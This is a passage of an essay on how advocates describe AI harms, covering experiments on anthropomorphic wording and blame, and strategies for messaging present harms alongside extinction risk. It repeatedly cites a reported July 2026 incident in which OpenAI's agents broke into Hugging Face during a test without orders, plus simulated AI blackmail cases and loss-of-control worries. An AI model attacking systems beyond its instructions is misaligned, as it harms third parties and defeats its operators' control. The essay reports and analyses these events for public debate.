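The table gives *Bayes factors*, which here show how many times more probable the results are if the wording has no effect than if it has one. Hou and colleagues treat a figure above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect, and a figure between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

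| Outcome | All four groups | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Fear of losing control | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |

Across all four groups, the evidence favours no effect on any of these outcomes. The evidence is weaker for the articles about language models, which are closest to what campaigners write about, and the result on losing control is inconclusive for those articles. The figures also depend on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible. When they halved that size and repeated the analysis, all five results for language models fell below 3. The study therefore counts against a large immediate effect but does not rule out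 a small one, or one that builds up over years of reading the news.

The experiment tested whether human-sounding articles about AI in general affect blame in a separate case. It did not test whether the description of the case itself affects blame, which matters more to campaigners. Everyone read the same stories about harm, in plain wording such as "a small restaurant uses an AI chatbot". Every story also had a person using the AI, and none involved a system that did something nobody had asked for.

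A fifth group of 97 people read articles about AI's dangers, including one on the simulated blackmail cases. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, while in the other four groups it rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. Their view of AI's effect on society also became more negative. An article's content therefore mattered more than whether it made AI sound human.

Fear of losing control seems not to have risen even in this group, where average agreement fell by 0.14 points, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four. But participants rated stronger claims after the reading than before it. The first set included the mild statement that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included a question about whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. The danger articles may well have made people more afraid than they would otherwise have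 been, but Hou and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Changing the description of the case itself

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) took the subject of *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* from a portrait that Christie's auctioned for $432,500 in 2018 and promoted as the creation of an algorithm. The money went to the French collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, an artist whose published code the collective had apparently adapted, received none of it.

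In the second experiment, about 320 people read about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist acting by itself. People who read the agent version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The same shift from artist to technologist appeared when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, and it did not depend on whether the work had sold at a prestigious auction or broken copyright law.

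In the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, anthropomorphic language moved responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who made it. It did not clear every human of blame, as critics of such language often fear. If hiring software worked the same way, "the AI decided to reject her" would shift blame from the employer to the software firm, but this is a guess because the experiment was about art. Technology Networks quotes co-author Iyad Rahwan applying the finding to accidents with autonomous vehicles, which the experiment did not cover either. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their agent version changed both what the AI did and how human it sounded, so either could have caused the shift.

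One experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories about harm involving an AI, including one where it gave people of high social status priority for COVID-19 vaccines and another about censored news. Some participants also read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. These human details raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. They did not lower the company's rating, which rose slightly from 5.63 to 6.04, a difference that could be due to chance.

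The company did receive less blame in another of Joo's experiments, in which 101 people divided 100% of the blame for showing violent videos to a small child. Describing the AI with human details raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and cut the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. But because the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Joo also used one-tailed tests, and neither change would be significant in a two-tailed test. The evidence that human-sounding descriptions shield companies is therefore weak. Campaigners also seldom describe software with personal details such as having a dog.

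Leaving out the company behind an AI may affect blame more than describing the AI with a human-sounding verb. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people judged an AI that helped decide which patients should receive medical care first. When they explained how much they blamed the AI, 36.7% mentioned its developer or user, and these people blamed the AI less than the others did. This is only a correlation, and people who already blamed the humans would be more likely to mention them. Still, it suggests that reminding readers of the people involved could reduce blame on the machine.

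### Who chose the harmful act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) changed the facts of a case rather than its wording. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were to blame.

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
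|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Blame depended heavily on whether the user had ordered the hacking, and hardly at all on whether the user had set the goal of making money. So when a person gives an AI a harmless task and it does damage, the most important fact for a reader assigning blame is who chose the damaging method.

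Adding detail to the scenario also changed how people assigned blame. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Blame on the user fell, but blame on the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Both comparisons use separately recruited groups, and the later participants were several years older on average, so the added detail may not explain the whole difference.

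Readers may also blame an employer less because software made the decision. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of sexism in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable, because they saw less prejudice behind the decision. Even the wording "the company's system rejected her" may therefore lead readers to underestimate the employer's responsibility. Information about the people who created the software can help. In one study, outrage was greater when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm.

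### Two opposite errors in a combined message

When a tool causes harm, describing it as an agent can hide the people who deployed it. "AI is keeping women out of jobs" leaves out the employer that bought the software, the firm that sold it and whoever decided not to test it for bias. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. A campaigner who blames "the AI" may give the employer a public excuse that would not be enough by itself in a Californian court.

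The opposite error is to use tool language for a system that acted without orders. "OpenAI used AI to hack Hugging Face" is wrong because nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in. It also suggests the wrong remedy. The police could deal with an employee who had ordered the break-in, but since nobody did, the company needs better containment and monitoring. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects to calling AI agents mere tools because a user gives an agent authority to act on the user's behalf. *Acting with AI* compares a chatbot with an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email still decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight may compare airlines, enter the payment details and complete the purchase without further approval.

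A blanket rule against agent language would therefore cause the second error. To make their texts sound less human, Hou and colleagues changed phrases like "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". That edit suits descriptions of hiring software, but in an account of the break-in it would falsely imply that a user ordered the attack.

Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool", a term between "tool" and "agent", for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and the conditions of its use. The phrase is too technical for most speeches, but a writer can make the same distinction with ordinary verbs. "The agents broke into the company's computers" describes an action without attributing feelings or malice to the agents. When the reasons matter, reporting what the agents wrote in their reasoning is safer than saying what they wanted.

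### Rewriting a muddled paragraph

This invented paragraph makes both errors. Its first case is adapted from one of the harm stories in Hou and colleagues' study.

> AI is turning on us. A restaurant's chatbot lied to a customer about nuts and almost killed her. Then AI was used to hack Hugging Face. How many more people will be hurt before AI is stopped?

"Lied" implies that the chatbot knew the truth and meant to deceive her. "Was used to hack" implies that somebody ordered the attack. The last sentence doesn't identify who should stop AI, or which of the two very different systems should be stopped. Before redrafting, the writer can list who did what.

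| Role | The chatbot | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Built the system | A software firm | OpenAI |
| Deployed it | A restaurant | OpenAI, in a test |
| Gave the instruction | The restaurant, to answer questions about allergies | OpenAI, to complete hacking exercises |
| Acted | The chatbot, by giving a wrong answer | Hundreds of agents, by attacking a company without orders |

Each case then fits into one sentence that covers all four roles, and a third sentence can link them:

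A software firm built a chatbot, a restaurant set it up to answer allergy questions, and the chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about nuts that almost killed her. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own AI agents on hacking exercises when hundreds of them broke into another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The restaurant and OpenAI both ran systems without enough checks, and the law should make both report such failures.

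The new version is more than twice as long and less dramatic. If Carro and Lagnado's result applies here, mentioning the software firm may also reduce blame on the restaurant. But the firm built the chatbot, so leaving the firm out to keep readers angry at the restaurant would mislead them.

Of these edits, the experiments best support stating whether anyone ordered the harmful act, because that fact changed blame by more than 35 points in the bank story. Naming the restaurant and the software firm has weaker support, from the correlation in *Blaming Humans and Machines* and the study in which the programmers' background raised outrage. The reason to replace "lied" with "gave a wrong answer" is almost entirely accuracy, since Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that human-sounding language changes blame or fear. A writer with little time would therefore do better to check whether anyone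 ordered the act and which companies were involved before looking for human-sounding verbs. None of the experiments compared whole paragraphs like these two, or measured whether the accurate version wins more support for a law.

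## How advocates propose to present the two concerns

Even with accurate wording, a campaigner must decide whether to mention both concerns and which to put first. Astral Codex Ten's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a split over this among people who fear catastrophe from AI. Incrementalists speak moderately to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares think the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The reviewer notes that each side sincerely holds its position and also happens to think its own message is the better publicity. This coincidence is a good reason not to rely on either side's confidence in its message.

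Advocates have proposed four strategies: leading with present harms, stating the extinction risk first, presenting both as one problem, and campaigning for a measure that both camps want. Some critics would drop existential claims altogether.

### Leading with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but they would campaign on its effects on jobs, children and relationships. They argue that when voters ignore a subject, lobbyists and officials decide the policy. In a five-country survey from June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about familiar harms would make AI more important to voters and create what they call "policy demand". They hope governments would then adopt measures that also cover catastrophic risks.

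Advocates would begin with two groups that worry about AI and often take part in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, feel more secure in their jobs but worry about AI in warfare (57%) and in politics (54%). World Guardians might accept a message about larger dangers sooner than Tech-Positive Urbanites, though the survey did not test this.

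The evidence supports the first half of the plan, raising demand, better than the second. Messages about jobs and children did best in the message test. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. But people who searched after reading about those deaths may have wanted rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers rather than for laboratories that test autonomous agents.

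Trippenbach and colleagues compare the two concerns to air quality, biodiversity and energy security, which were separate issues until campaigners united them as "the environment". The analogy explains how a shared label can build a large movement, but it doesn't show that a law against one problem solves another, since cleaner air does not by itself save a species.

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that campaigns could stall at age limits or parental controls, which calm the public without giving regulators any new powers, or could provoke the industry into organising against them. They argue that campaigners must keep going after the first success and present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules. They suggest compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. Public anger about a chatbot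 could lead to any of these four measures, which could also apply to a more dangerous system. No campaign has yet shown that narrow rules, such as age limits, lead to broader ones.

### Stating the extinction risk first

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Soares gives four reasons against campaigning on job loss, bioterrorism or data centres' water use instead of extinction. He argues that this is dishonest and people notice, and that it is probably unnecessary because officials will listen to the real argument. He adds that the remedies for those problems would not stop superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to unfamiliar ones.

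His evidence that officials will listen comes mostly from private meetings. At one dinner, guests who were worried about AI talked only about terrorists or Iranian nuclear material. The elected official they were talking to replied that he was much more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) reports that before the book was published, Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Endorsing a book is also easier than voting for a treaty. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that an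 audience could become more worried after hearing the message, but those people had chosen to attend.

Soares and one of the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian bill, drew opposite lessons after the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and Soares had advised its drafters to name the extinction threat openly. The drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat, because Senator Ted Cruz had described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China and J.D. Vance had described it as a gift to established firms. Soares concedes that the evidence fits both views.

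In the comments on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, one reader objected that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and could not think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. They therefore disagreed partly about the goal. A campaigner who needs a majority this year could reasonably choose a different message from one who wants to change what politicians will discuss in three years.

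*AI 185 preference cascade* reports that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, and people were finally talking openly about the danger. Plain speaking may have contributed to this. But a commenter on Soares's post had argued in 2025 that Washington was becoming more receptive almost entirely because AI was becoming more capable, and the July break-in later strengthened that explanation.

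More basically, the blunt message depends on claims many listeners will doubt. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book does not settle: how hard it is to align an AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A listener who is unsure about any of them has a reason to reject "everyone dies".

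Speakers who are worried about AI but not certain of catastrophe can still say so plainly. One commenter who rejects the book's title suggests saying that there is a real existential threat and that society is doing too little about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who gave the book a qualified endorsement, doubted that AI's current course would lead to extinction but still supported precautions. Yudkowsky defends the blunter warning in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). Asked about alarmism, he said that some people would "maybe" be turned off, but that somebody had to say what was happening.

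### Treating both as parts of one problem

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's present harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Advocates of presenting the two concerns together reject this separation.

Price thinks limited money and attention are a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, so that specialists don't work inefficiently in isolation. Critics of existential warnings treat the same limits as a reason to choose one kind. Price also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who say that decisions made about a technology now can heavily constrain later ones. For example, a law that lets companies keep their hiring software secret could also make it harder to inspect more powerful systems in ten years.

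This argument supports joint research and regulation, but it gives a speaker only a loose connection between the two concerns. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a causal connection. On the usual view, which she calls *decisive*, an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On her *accumulative* view, many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and public trust over the years. A further shock, which need not be large, then causes failures that spread between systems until society collapses beyond recovery.

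Suppose deepfakes have taught people to distrust official announcements, automation has cut tax revenue, and criminals are using AI to attack hospitals. A country could survive any one of these, but if an epidemic arrived while it faced all three, the government might have no money, no working hospitals and no way to persuade people to stay at home.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) made a related argument two years earlier. A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, even if it isn't one itself. In one of the paper's examples, states race for leadership in AI, cooperate less, neglect safety and become more likely to go to war. This could happen without AI that has human-level general intelligence.

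Both papers argue that such paths are possible, but neither tests whether the public finds them convincing. Kasirzadeh also does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie. A sceptic could accept that hiring software discriminates and still doubt that harms of this kind could add up to the end of civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord also holds that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event, not a series of bad ones. Kasirzadeh thinks a slow path can lead to the same irreversible outcome, which seems right if the outcome is what makes a catastrophe existential.

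The accumulative account poses another problem for a combined message because it connects harms from today's tools to existential risk without needing any AI to act on its own. A listener could fully accept it and conclude that rogue agents hardly matter. A speaker who wants to warn about agents still has to explain how they add to the damage, for instance by attacking the computer systems that a weakened society depends on.

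### Campaigning for measures both sides want

Two groups can support the same law for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that AI ethics and AI safety should look for shared problems, and they leave open whether the two communities can or should reconcile their philosophies. The opportunities they identify include rules for auditing and incident reporting that give the public real oversight.

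Their evidence for this opportunity comes from the small set of papers that engage with the other field or bring the two sets of concerns together. Among papers written to connect the fields, 13 of 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, compared with only 1 of 21 from AI ethics. But 7 of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field discussed it. This one measure suggests that some of the safety field's harshest critics could be allies. The numbers are small, and a language model sorted the papers by theme without an independent human check.

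Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to discuss their differences openly. They contrast this with "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each group pursues its own agenda and avoids the hard questions, but they accept that coexistence can hold a broad coalition together in front of regulators. They wrote about research, and a public campaign might need less agreement than they ask for. A campaign for a single law could rely on coexistence for a while.

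The two groups are likely to disagree again when somebody drafts the law. Ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to hold people accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with whether systems are technically reliable. Both might support "independent audits" but want auditors to examine different things. They also disagree about models that anyone can download, because open access spreads power but makes misuse easier. Soares would add that a measure mild enough for everyone to support may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

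A supporter of the strategy can reply that a weak reporting law still produces information that neither side has now. Soares himself allows for this kind of cooperation, writing that speakers can tell a senator what they believe and then work with the senator where their interests overlap.

### Leaving existential claims out

Some critics of the four strategies think speakers should not raise existential risk at all. Freire and colleagues cite an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms, which is the distraction hypothesis applied to governments. Others object because they think existential claims are false. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, compares OpenAI's July test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one would avoid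 crashing long enough to win a competition. A person can call such a test negligent without believing anything about the far future.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the claim that warnings distract individual readers, but not against the claim that they distract governments. Price answers that anyone who sets aside a warning of disaster needs very strong evidence, and he gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Before it exploded in 1986, engineers warned that its seals could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

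The rule applies more to regulators and scientific journals than to individual speakers. A lawyer who represents rejected job applicants can leave out extinction without denying the risk, just as a heart specialist can give a talk without mentioning cancer. The critics' advice is harder to follow for someone who believes the danger is real. Leaving out extinction also doesn't mean leaving out agents, since Newport's comparison works only because the cars drive themselves.

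### When a campaign about children becomes misleading

A campaigner who fears above all that people will lose control of AI might spend a year speaking to parents about chatbots because she has read that messages about children persuade more people. Soares would call this dishonest even if everything she told them were true. He also predicts that it would fail because her arguments would sound slightly wrong. For example, she might ask for annual reports while believing that everyone might die. He argues that listeners may not guess her real concern but will sense that something is "fishy". He supports this with anecdotes but offers no test.

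His examples show that whether a statement is candid or evasive can depend on what the speaker believes. He lists the remark that nobody wants terrorists to build biological weapons with AI's help as a bad statement only when the speaker thinks superintelligence is the more pressing danger. A biologist who mainly fears engineered diseases could make the same remark honestly.

Soares's standard seems too strict if it requires people to state their main motive every time they speak. Someone can care about both children and human survival, and most political alliances include people with mixed motives. Trippenbach and colleagues have also published their strategy under their own names, so it is hardly a secret. A hostile journalist could therefore read the paper aloud to parents who had never heard of it.

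A campaigner's demands matter more than how often she mentions her motive. Suppose she tells parents that a testing law will protect their children, but the tests she helps draft cover only hacking and escape from human control. She has then used the parents' worry to get a law that doesn't help them. If the tests also cover how chatbots treat vulnerable teenagers, the parents get what she promised, and her other reason for wanting the law does them no harm. She should also answer truthfully if asked what worries her most.

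Blunt messages can also mislead. In the comments on Soares's post, one person objected to telling officials that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". Arguing from the standpoint of someone who puts the risk at about 25%, he said that a badly designed halt could make things much worse. He loosely compared this to the Iranian leftists who called for an end to the Shah's rule but could not control what replaced it. If he repeated the slogan because it was effective, he would be hiding part of what he believes.

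### Whether one measure can cover both harms

A campaign that unites people behind a law may still disappoint supporters who care more about the other harm if the law addresses only one. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act and California's AB 316 address different problems. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act in Congress after the break-in at Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that Lieu presented the 15-page bill as a response to advanced models that have "gone rogue" or have too few safeguards. AB 316 prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

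| | AI Kill Switch Act | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Almost no help, since the tool has not escaped anyone's control | Stops the employer from simply blaming the software, though applicants must still prove their case |
| Agents that break into a company | Could limit the damage if somebody notices in time | Stops the laboratory from simply blaming its agents |
| A loss of control over advanced AI | Helps only if people can still use the switch | No use afterwards, but may make companies more careful beforehand |

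The switch is less suited to the risk it targets than its name suggests. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A switch would have made little difference to the attack without monitoring to alert someone who could use it. AB 316 is useful against a wider range of harms, but it works through lawsuits, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that ends civilisation. It might still influence a company that expects to pay damages for smaller, earlier accidents.

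Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence is a more extreme example of a measure aimed at one danger, because even perfect enforcement would leave today's hiring software in use.

A safeguard against one harm sometimes makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. They propose that researchers systematically study how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict. Until such studies exist, a campaigner can at least name one case of each harm and ask how the proposed law would have changed the outcome.

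### One proposal written in four ways

Mandatory incident reporting passes this test fairly well, depending on how the law defines an incident. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to disclose as much detail as it did about the July attack, and *AI 185 preference cascade* mentions an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI chose not to disclose. To give early warning about agents, a law would have to cover near misses as well as damage. To help with biased hiring, reporting would need to be paired with audits, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and there is nothing to report until someone finds a pattern across applicants.

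The following invented messages all ask for such a law. One that leads with present harms might read:

> Some parents have lost a teenager to suicide after conversations with an AI chatbot. Other families shouldn't have to learn from a lawsuit that a product has put children in danger. AI companies should have to report every serious incident to an independent regulator, so officials can investigate before another child is hurt.

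Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view could write:

> AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human, and nobody knows how to control them. If they succeed, we expect everyone to die. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company although nobody had told them to. Companies should have to report such incidents. Reporting won't save us, but it would show governments why they must stop the race.

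A message based on Kasirzadeh's account would connect the harms:

> Biased software turns down job applicants, fake videos mislead voters, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company. Each harm weakens something we rely on, and together they could leave society too fragile to survive a crisis or control more powerful AI. Companies should have to report every kind of serious AI harm, so governments can notice how the harms combine.

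A coalition that had not settled its disagreement could say:

> Some of us worry most about AI that discriminates against people today, and others about AI that escapes human control. We still disagree about which danger is greater, and you don't have to take a side. Either way, a company whose AI causes serious harm or acts against its instructions should have to report it to an independent body that can investigate.

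| Message | What a listener has to believe | What a listener can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | Chatbots can endanger children, and companies may not disclose it | Every claim about agents and extinction |
| Extinction first | Superhuman AI is achievable, uncontrollable and deadly | The importance of present tool harms |
| One problem | Separate harms can add up to a collapse | A sudden takeover by machines |
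| Shared measure | Serious failures deserve an outside investigation | Either of the two worries |

The message about extinction requires the audience to believe the most for the least immediate return, because advocates who use it say that the law they are requesting will not be enough. Someone who thinks everyone will die could hardly claim more for a reporting rule. The message that connects the harms is the hardest to explain in 60 words, because it leaves only one clause to explain how weakened institutions lead to collapse, and a sceptic will notice the gap.

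The coalition's message requires listeners to believe the least, and someone like Newport could sign it. It also gives people who have never thought about AI no particular reason to start thinking about it. But its phrase "or acts against its instructions" would make companies report an agent's misbehaviour before anyone was hurt. The message about children has no such phrase, so legislators responding to that message might write a law that covered chatbots but not the next break-in.

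A critic who wants to leave existential risk out could deliver the message about children as written without hiding anything. A campaigner whose main fear is loss of control could add, "I also support this law because I'm afraid of losing control of AI." That would answer Soares's charge of dishonesty, but it would bring back the claim the strategy was meant to avoid.
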